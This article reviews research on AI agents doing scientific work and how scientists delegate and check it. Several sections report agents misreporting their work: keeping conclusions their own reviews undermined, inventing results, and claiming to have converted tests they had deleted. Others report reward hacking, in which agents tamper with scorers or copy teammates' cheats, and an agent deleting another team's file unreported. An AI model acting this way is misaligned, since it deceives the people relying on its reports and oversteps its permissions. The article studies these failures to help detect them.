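The largest of the three studies, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), turned published papers into 100 tasks. Each agent received the state of the field and an unresolved problem, but not the paper's conclusions. Seventy tasks were fully open-ended, and 30 had a score to improve. Eight combinations of model and harness did every task once. An AI judge examined the code, data and logs of all 800 runs and sorted what went wrong into 45 patterns.

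By the judge's count, in 82.5% of the runs the agent found a critical flaw during its own review but reported the conclusion unchanged. In one run, an agent forecasting demand for heating and cooling claimed that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had hardly learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent knew that more than 60% is typical. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its self-review, yet it opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network or comparing with a simpler forecast would have taken little effort.

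Agents also often overstated their results while hiding negative ones (78% of runs) and described methods that their code did not implement (72%). Crashes and similar engineering problems made up only 8% of recorded failures. The share of runs with invented results ranged from 3% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 36% for Qwen3.7-Max.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Fei and colleagues measured false alarms. On 50 runs labelled by experts, about 85% of the patterns their judge reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the patterns the experts had found. But they give no separate figure for each pattern, and they say their labels are less certain for the group about depth of thought, which includes the 82.5% figure. The judge also had to write a detailed section on every stage of the research, and a program sent thin analyses back. It recorded an average of 16 failures per run, and these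 requirements may have led it to report problems everywhere.

The three lists of failures are more similar than their labels suggest. Lee and colleagues found insufficient backtracking in more than half of the runs they read, using the term for an agent that sees a shortfall and merely documents it. That is very close to the most common pattern in Fei and colleagues' count, although they count failures to change a plan separately, at only about 3% of the total. Kirgis and colleagues describe the same behaviour when agents answer a damning review with a caveat. In all three studies, the agents often failed after they had found the problem.

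Agents also sometimes turned to easier work. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, the score was the average of six parts. An agent correctly identified the part that was lowering its average, which scored −12.1, and tried once to improve it, without success. It then worked on a part where it was already ahead, raising that part's score from 0.38 to 0.79 and the average by 0.07. Halving the −12.1 deficit would have raised the average by about 1.0.

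### Why agents report unfinished work as done

One explanation is that training rewards models for passing a check. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score depends only on whether a test passes, a shortcut scores as high as real work. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a long-known problem that developers have to prevent by designing training tasks carefully. The same training could teach a model to write a confident closing summary, if the developer scores the summary too.

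The most direct evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents multi-step tasks in which they can take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification or altering the function that scores them. Thirteen models took shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model that differs mainly in having had less reinforcement learning. Both models are old, and one pair can't show how strong the effect is in current models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

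Training can evidently reduce cheating as well. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

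| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning is now standard for leading models, so a spread this wide suggests that the details of training matter a lot. Gray Swan only tested finished models, so we can't tell from its results which details matter.

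A low cheating rate on Gray Swan's test doesn't guarantee honest research papers. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on that test, but 11 of its 15 papers failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. The two tests measure different things, and a mismatch between a paper and its code may be carelessness rather than cheating. Length probably also contributes to the difference in results, since a research project offers many more opportunities to cheat than one short task.

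How often agents cheat can vary widely with the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the testing organisation METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. The figures are much lower in everyday use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) had an AI judge look for agents that oversold their success in thousands of real programming sessions. It found severe cases, meaning blatant ones or ones with serious consequences, in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of those at Zhang's organisation, Transluce. An ordinary exaggeration in a summary would not count as severe. Unlike the research runs, these sessions also had a user who could object.

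A second proposed cause is deference to the user. An agent that has learned to please people may tell them what they seem to want to hear, and someone who delegates a project usually wants to hear that it is finished. Schwartz suspected something like this when Claude gave him empty verification documents. Bertran and colleagues found that agents supported a hypothesis far more often when the request encouraged them to, but that experiment concerned the conclusion of an analysis and did not directly test whether an agent would claim to have finished one.

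An agent's tendency to avoid failure is easier to test. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, a course project posted online, gave four models a simple sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and rules. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated to pass the tests, even when the prompt prohibited it, and often acknowledged that they were cheating. They put passing the tests ahead of the user's instructions, which is hard to describe as deference. The models included Claude Opus 4, now several generations old. A test that isolates deference would have to keep the task the same and change only whether the user seems to want a finished result or would welcome a partial one.

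The third possible explanation is lost context. Salle and colleagues showed that summaries made during a long session omit many of the user's instructions, and Wang and colleagues found that agents then break some of the omitted instructions. Kirgis and colleagues describe "instruction drift", in which their agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request reviews and how long the paper could be. Lost context would explain this, although an agent can also ignore a rule that is still in its context. It might also explain the "41/41", if the original plan was no longer in the agent's context when it reviewed its work.

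This explanation fits other cases badly. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and immediately announced that it had converted the tests. The heating forecast report contained both the word "uninterpretable" and the headline. *Into the Unknown* allows a rough comparison, because Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 worked in the same harness with the same maximum context. Opus 5 falsely claimed to have done work in 11 papers, and Opus 5.5 in two. A larger window can't explain that improvement, so it must come from the model, though Opus 5.5 may also make better use of the text in its window.

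Fei and colleagues offer a different kind of explanation: an agent's self-review is only more text, and nothing in the system forces a change when the review finds a fatal flaw. They conclude that the underlying fault lies in the models, not in any particular harness, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. However, their experiment can't separate the effects of the model from those of the harness, because no model ran in more than one harness and six of the eight ran in Claude Code.

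Whatever the cause, a harness could withhold the report until the agent had corrected either the result or the claim, an idea that Fei and colleagues suggest but did not test. Asking again seems too weak, because 134 of the 135 submissions in *Into the Unknown* were incomplete despite the relaunch loop. An agent's longer runs also scored no better than its shorter ones. A stronger check would compare the outputs with a list that the agent could not edit after the start. This would have caught the four missing kernel runs, but not a hypothesis that the agent never considered, because nothing in the files would show that it was missing.

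## Evidence on agents that check other agents and published papers

If agents often report results that their own reviews have undermined, an obvious remedy is to have someone else review the work. People are too slow to review all of it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of agents took a few weeks to produce notes, drafts, proofs and code that the researchers estimate they would need months to review. Scientists therefore ask other agents to check such work, and have begun to use them to check published literature too. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) describes them as adept at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases.

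### A research community made of agents

Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints, led the broadest test so far, which appeared in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises it. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, an arrangement that dates back to Schmidgall and Moor's *AgentRxiv* (2025). The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The operators provided hardware, budgets and topics, and were supposed to leave the code and the papers to the agents.

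In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting a headline result. They behaved better than the agents Fei and colleagues saw working alone, possibly because the community came to give negative results the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. But nobody knows how many of the other 42 agents also had something to correct.

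During the last week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its usual referees read only the text of a submission. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If flawed and corrected drafts arrive equally often, a draft that draws this objection has a 52% chance of being flawed (11 in 21), compared with 50% before review.

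The editor did better by looking at the code. When the referees ran out of credit and stopped working, it opened the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

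A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' ratings were therefore better than chance, but an author who fixed only the major problems would still have run a real risk that a minor one would overturn the conclusion.

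### What running the code can't settle

Maier also reports that agents recomputed headline findings from saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. This doesn't contradict the 77 overturned conclusions, because the two checks test different things. Recomputing a number from its output file shows that the reported number matches the file. Running a script based on a criticism redoes the analysis another way and shows whether the conclusion still holds.

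Neither check helps much if everyone misunderstands what the data are. Agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, the messages a server sends when it gets too many requests, as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Rerunning the plotting script would have produced the same plot without revealing the mistake.

Interpretation was the weakest part of the agents' work. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. This is a mistake because a null result can also be compatible with a real effect. For example, a hypothetical measurement of 5 ± 4 is compatible with both zero and an effect of 10.

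The study also had two Gemini models, which read only the text, compare 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints. The models rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for how well the claims matched the evidence. I would not put much weight on these ratings, because all 21 text-only judging setups in another part of the study failed a basic test with word-scrambled text, and the agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured system for replicating results.

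The setting suited automated checking unusually well. Most of the experiments involved training or examining language models of at most 14 billion parameters, so another agent could rerun them. It could also use the ledger to find which file to open. An agent reviewing a paper on galaxy formation may find no saved outputs and could need a supercomputer to repeat the simulation.

### 872 errors in astrophysics

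Casey Handmer used Claude Opus 5.5 to check published papers for errors. In a post that circulated in November 2026, Handmer announced that the project had audited 50,000 papers and found nearly 1,000 major errors, most of them still uncorrected. The project's website lists 872.

Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that the project screened the 50,000 papers only shallowly, for signs such as retractions, copied text and leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little. The 872 errors come from 659 papers that the project checked in more depth, starting with the 200 most cited. Greg Durrett is a computer scientist who works with astronomers, and one of them, Paul Torrey, looked at a few of the items on papers he knew.

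The first item on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on the mass–metallicity relation, the tendency of heavier galaxies to have a larger share of elements heavier than helium. Astronomers infer that share from the brightness of certain lines in a galaxy's light, using a formula called a calibration, and different calibrations give different answers. Ma and colleagues reported that their simulated galaxies matched the observed relation as it changed over cosmic time. According to the audit, the match depends on using different calibrations for different epochs.

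The concern is reasonable, since a change of formula can look like a change in the galaxies. Torrey thinks that calling the simulations a match is perhaps generous, but that the evidence supports it and it isn't an error. He also found the audit's "correct" version of the claim barely readable. That version relies on a single calibration, PP04, which astronomers generally avoid doing because every calibration has known uncertainties. Torrey co-authored one of the papers that the audit lists as critical of the 2015 result, so he had no obvious reason to be lenient toward that result.

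The fourth item, which the reply also addresses, concerns a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on simulating supernovae. Their method divides the momentum of an explosion among the neighbouring parcels of gas. Momentum has a direction, so pushes of +10 and −10 on opposite sides cancel. According to the audit, the method then boosts the push on each neighbour separately, which breaks the exact conservation that the paper claims. If the two pushes were multiplied by 2 and 1.5, for example, they would become +20 and −15, leaving a total of +5 instead of zero. Whether this makes the paper wrong depends on whether the claim covers the boosted pushes and whether another step restores the balance. Someone could find out by running the method on one explosion in uneven gas and adding up the momentum, but no such calculation can settle whether the word "match" was too generous.

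Durrett supports the aim of correcting the literature with AI, but complains that people have had to spend time fixing the AI's errors in this attempt. To check a flag, an expert has to reopen the paper, work out what the flag means, and remember why the field does things the way it does. If each flag took one hour, an invented figure, 872 flags would take about 22 working weeks. Torrey examined too few items to show what share of the list is wrong, so Durrett's claim that "a lot" of the errors are the AI's own is plausible but not established.

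### Why most flags can be false

A checker can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when real errors are rare. In the invented example below, an agent catches 90% of wrong claims and mistakenly flags 5% of sound ones.

| Claims checked | Wrong claims | Wrong claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from published papers | 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
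| 1,000 from an agent's first drafts | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The same checker is useful on the drafts, but its flags on the published papers are mostly false alarms. Even if it caught every wrong claim in the papers, the share of flags that were real would rise only from 15% to 17%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9% before most of the flags were real. If each of the 659 papers in the astrophysics audit contained 30 claims to check, a false-alarm rate of 4.4% would produce about 872 flags even if every claim were sound.

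Most reports of progress concern recall, the share of real errors that a checker finds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested agents on economics papers that evaluate policies. Recall was about 30% eighteen months before their September report, and in July 2026 Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99% on papers with a single error. But their figures for precision, the share of flags that are real errors, come from an earlier model, so there is no false-alarm rate to go with the 99%. Гоменюк (2026), in the Russian news article *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99% and that language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies.

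Recall can be much lower on errors that arose naturally. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports a best recall of 46.7% on 92 real mismatches between papers and their code. Older models may explain some of the gap. According to the same paper, no system yet reruns the experiments for a whole conference, although AI has reviewed papers at that scale.

An example from mathematics is more encouraging. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, which a co-author had already noticed. Some of the other findings were counterexamples to published theorems. A mathematician can test a claim that a lemma fails for n = 2 in a few minutes, so even a false alarm would waste little time. A few dozen papers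 in one person's specialties can't establish a general rate, and Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know what the AI missed in the papers it passed.

A flag is therefore much more useful if it comes with something the reader can run or work out quickly. If Handmer's project had required a failing calculation for every item, the list would probably be much shorter, but it would have lost some fair criticisms of wording and emphasis.

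### When a rejected shortcut still spreads

Catching an error may not be enough if other agents can see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

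When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted submission that cheated, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

The presence of teammates was only part of the cause. Team agents had also read a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, so agents were much less honest once they knew what the check rewarded, even without seeing another agent cheat. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats agents could see, the cheating rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

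In one experiment, a second agent decided whether to accept each submission, and it accepted only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were marked as rejected. Agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat, which may be why the label gave limited protection. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record helps.

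Warnings worked best early, before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it already showed the cheat as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated.

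Behavior varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Scientific work rarely includes a test that only a cheat can pass, although this can happen when the reference contains a mistake, like the sign error that Linghu and Wang found. A closer parallel is code that many sessions share. If nobody had questioned Nguyen's factor of 0.27, it would have stayed in the repository as accepted work, and a later agent could have taken it as a sign that such factors are allowed. Vaid's results make this a reasonable concern, but they don't show how often it happens, because an agent doing a real analysis may, like Nguyen's, not recognise that it is taking a shortcut.

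### A team in which nobody tests the whole

Agents that divide up a project can also fail without cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

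The agents were told to produce a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with perfect choices, this would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. Meeting both goals was therefore impossible, and the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. Teams caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent did, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points with Opus 4.7. With two less capable models, the gap was only one point (Sonnet 4.6) and five points (Opus 4.1).

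Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. A programmer assigned one module might never run the finished program on patient records. A programmer that did run it and saw it miss cases might explain the problem away or treat fixing it as someone else's job.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap on this task, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On its own, naming a safety lead helped with three of the five models and gave uneven results with the other two.

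Unlike most data analysis, this task has no right answer. A team that missed more cases also spent less money, and the researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard. Dividing the work among agents is more familiar in science. Lahlou and colleagues' translated plant model had errors that appeared only when the agents joined modules that had each passed their tests. By analogy, a team of agents that splits an analysis into selection, background and fit needs one agent, or preferably a person, to run the whole analysis on a case with a known answer. No one has yet shown that such a "correctness lead" helps in science as much as a safety lead did here, and the models in this study are several releases old.

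### When reviewers share blind spots

Adding reviewers, like repeating a run, can't correct a blind spot they all share. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of errors, two together miss 4%. But if half of each reviewer's misses are errors that no reviewer running on the same model would notice, any number of such reviewers will still miss at least 10% of errors. Maier reports that agents in the 936-agent study shared blind spots because so many ran on the same model families.

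Using the same model for the reviewer and the agents it checks doesn't always cause this problem. In Vaid's experiment, both ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the reviewer still rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rule was explicit, and the violation was visible in the code.

Agents seem more likely to miss the same error when it comes from a gap in the model's knowledge or an implicit assumption. A model from a different company may miss the error too, as Schwartz found with GPT and Gemini. Giving each reviewer different instructions and documents, as Moreno and colleagues did, should help catch oversights, but it can't correct physics that the underlying model gets wrong.

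Some newer systems try to make the checker more independent. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), separate agents, each with its own context, make and judge the claims to reduce self-confirmation. In Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the first agent revises the paper. The second design seems stronger because the rerun produces a number that doesn't depend on either model's opinion, but the reviewer could still accept a wrong formula and rerun it perfectly. To measure how much a different model adds, researchers could plant the same conceptual errors in a set of analyses, have reviewers from the same family and from another one rerun them, and count the errors that only the reviewer from the other family finds. They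 would also need to include sound analyses to count that reviewer's false alarms.

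## Surveys and interviews: what scientists delegate and what they check

Scientists still have to decide whether to believe an analysis, however many agents review it. Surveys, interviews and usage records give some idea of how they decide and how much they delegate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran several of the largest studies. These companies can see how people use their products, but they also have a commercial interest in the findings.

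### How many scientists use agents

Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had adequate training.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. While 81% had used AI in research, only 20% used a coding agent such as Claude Code more than once a week, including 39% of economists and 4% of education researchers. Anthropic recruited participants by offering access to paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted scientists who were already curious about agents.

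In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang (2026) estimated that 2.1% of scientists whose profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub link to their researcher ID used Claude Code in February 2026. Yang projected that this would reach about 10% by the end of the year if growth continued. The estimate covers only scientists with linked profiles, and it presumably misses work that they keep private.

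Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions on consumer plans in August and September 2026. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The first column of figures covers Claude's Chat and Cowork products, and the last gives Anthropic's estimate of how researchers spend their time.

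| Task | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions | Researchers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

Scientists mainly delegate data analysis to Claude Code. They use it much less for ideas, which 528 scientists in an accompanying survey ranked as the most important activity for research results.

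OpenAI's figures seem to contradict this. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. But according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a scientist needed to send only three such messages to count. Someone who sent three messages about ideas and 300 about code would count fully in OpenAI's percentage and hardly at all in Anthropic's.

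### How they check

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts that researchers wrote in July and August 2025. Each researcher described one recent programming task, how they had used AI for it, and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. Nearly all of them worked in the United States. An account could mention several ways of checking the output.

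| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation, published work or reference code | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Ran a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
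| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Did the calculation by hand | 1.2% |
| Compared with another AI | 0.4% |

Some of the low figures may be too low because O'Brien and colleagues counted automated tests only when a researcher clearly described them, and treated "I tested it" as running the code. People also leave things out of short answers. Still, 28.7% of the same researchers said they regularly used unit tests, about ten times the share that mentioned tests in their answers.

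Running the code reveals crashes, but most of the errors in Zhang and Branson's neuroscience conversions and in OmicsBench were in code that ran. This was the most common check in 2025. Most of these researchers used ChatGPT, and only seven named Claude Code as their main tool. Someone who copies code from a chatbot finds out whether it runs by trying it. An agent has usually run the code already and fixed whatever stopped it, so running it again adds little unless the scientist also examines the output or tries new data.

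The researchers' confidence in their own checking was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves than to which checks they reported. It was not reliably associated with those checks. A scientist who is sure an analysis was checked properly may therefore have done no more checking than one who has doubts.

Liao and colleagues measured checking from scientists' ChatGPT messages. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. This share doesn't measure how often scientists review the output, because they can read or rerun a script without sending another message, and a follow-up may only ask for clearer wording. To protect privacy, OpenAI had software sort the messages without anyone reading them. 许 (2026)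 points out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that no one could therefore verify the categories by hand.

### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK and analysed a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They used language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions within their fields, such as protein structures. They estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research.

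Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Codreanu, interviewed by Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, calls this a "verification tax". Of the scientists who saved time, 88% spent more than a tenth of it on verification, and nearly half spent more than a quarter.

Verification can mean reading code or a proof in mathematics and computer science, or running a laboratory test in the life sciences. Codreanu expects verification to remain necessary, at least in the short and medium term, even if models become very good.

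According to Gamble, 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the last two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many of those hypotheses are worth considering, but the survey didn't assess their quality, and a longer backlog could also contain more weak ideas. Nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, possibly because familiar problems are easier to check. Schwartz chose the C-parameter partly for that reason.

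The seven hours are harder to interpret because, to estimate a saving, a scientist has to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. Suppose an agent makes 20 diagnostic plots in ten minutes, and each would have taken 12 minutes by hand. The scientist might report saving almost four hours. But if they would have made only three plots by hand, the agent saved them 26 minutes and gave them 17 extra plots, which may be valuable but are not saved time. The estimate also leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. If Nguyen had accepted the factor of 0.27, the time saved would have counted as a gain.

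O'Brien and colleagues cite one experiment in which an AI assistant made software developers substantially faster, and another in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The 251 scientists surveyed in OpenAI's study estimated that AI made them almost twice as fast overall, and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. About 45% also said that time spent checking or correcting the output limited AI's value. 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the estimates, saying that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

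Self-reports are better evidence of where scientists find AI useful than of how much time it saves. If people exaggerate by about the same amount for every task, coding may still be the task that benefits most, even if the "three times" estimate is wrong.

Output is easier to count than time, but it can also be misleading. In Anthropic's survey of social scientists, agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they did not report submitting more new papers to journals. The agent users may also have already been more productive before they had agents. For this reason, Anthropic is also running an experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code.

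### Seventeen interviews

The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Many wanted to hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and doing repetitive administration. Several checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

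Ai2 grouped what the scientists wanted into five dimensions of trust:

- validation, meaning that someone can check the agent's work;
- privacy, meaning that the agent protects sensitive information;
- objectivity, meaning that it avoids bias, including bias towards what the scientist hopes to find;
- accountability, meaning that a person answers for the result;
- transparency, meaning that people can see what the agent did.

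A correct answer satisfies only part of this. An agent might fit a patient dataset perfectly after opening confidential files it had no permission to read, or reach a sound conclusion in a literature review without saying which papers it left out. Ai2 proposes tests for both kinds of failure but still has to develop them with scientists.

The scientists disagreed about how much to delegate to AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) mentions a biologist who would not use AI to generate research ideas and an anthropologist who could imagine it writing routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about using AI to review other people's unpublished work. They were divided between excitement about faster progress and what Ai2 calls existential concern about the future role of human scientists.

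Ai2 drew the 17 participants from a network it had built through earlier surveys, and describes the study as exploratory. The study can show which concerns exist, but not how common they are.

### Whether delegating erodes the ability to check

Scientists who delegate analysis for years may lose the skill to check it, and students who always delegate may never gain it. Sokol (2026) interviewed astrophysicists on both sides of the debate for *The Last Astronomers*, a June feature in *Science*. Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist at Berkeley, argues that students develop the intuition they later need through the supposed grunt work. He writes that a student who skips the confusion has "forfeited the experience" rather than saved time. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoc at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, fears that in 50 years nobody will know how to do anything. He also used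 Claude to write a relativity textbook in about two hours and was checking it for errors when Sokol met him.

Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the same centre, thinks astronomers should use whatever finds the truth faster. She says it is "very narcissistic" to hold answers back so that people can have the pleasure of discovery. David Hogg of New York University takes nearly the opposite view, that people do astrophysics because they want to and that training students is one of its purposes. Their disagreement is partly about what science is for, so better data on skills would not settle it.

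Garraffo's experience supports the worry about checking, though. She asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact solution to a hard problem about rotating black holes, in a theory she had worked on early in her career. Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper, but when she read it, she realised that it only restated existing ideas in a convoluted way. Her deputy, Rafael Martínez-Galarza, says he is in a "sweet spot" because he learned to code and supervise before these tools arrived.

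Some skills matter more than others for checking. Nguyen needed to know that damping depends on direction, but not to remember how a numerical library stores a matrix. The difficulty is that scientists often learn about the phenomena they study while struggling with software details like this.

O'Brien and colleagues describe less experienced programmers who trusted the AI more than themselves and experienced ones who trusted themselves more, though both groups reported much the same checks. They also cite an experiment in which beginners struggled to understand AI-generated code even when it was correct. In Anthropic's survey, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. The available measurements are indirect, but people still learning to judge an analysis may be the ones who delegate most.

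None of this shows that delegation caused anyone to lose a skill, because inexperienced people have always found checking harder. A direct test would randomly assign students to do their first few analyses with or without an agent, then count how many planted errors each group finds in an unfamiliar analysis when working without AI.

Whether to delegate a task may also depend on the scientist. One early-career biologist told Ai2 about deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students. According to EconoTimes, Ai2 thinks automating a familiar procedure may simply save an experienced scientist time, while a trainee might benefit from doing it alone.

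### Who answers for the result

Current rules hold people responsible for a paper's contents. arXiv, the server where most physicists post their preprints, does not accept a language model as an author because a program cannot take that responsibility. The British newspaper Morning Star explained this rule when others hailed the gluon paper written with OpenAI as the first with an AI author. Schwartz encountered the same rule.

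Most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but few declare it, according to Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen whom 许 quotes. Many journals restrict or prohibit AI in peer review, yet more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts.

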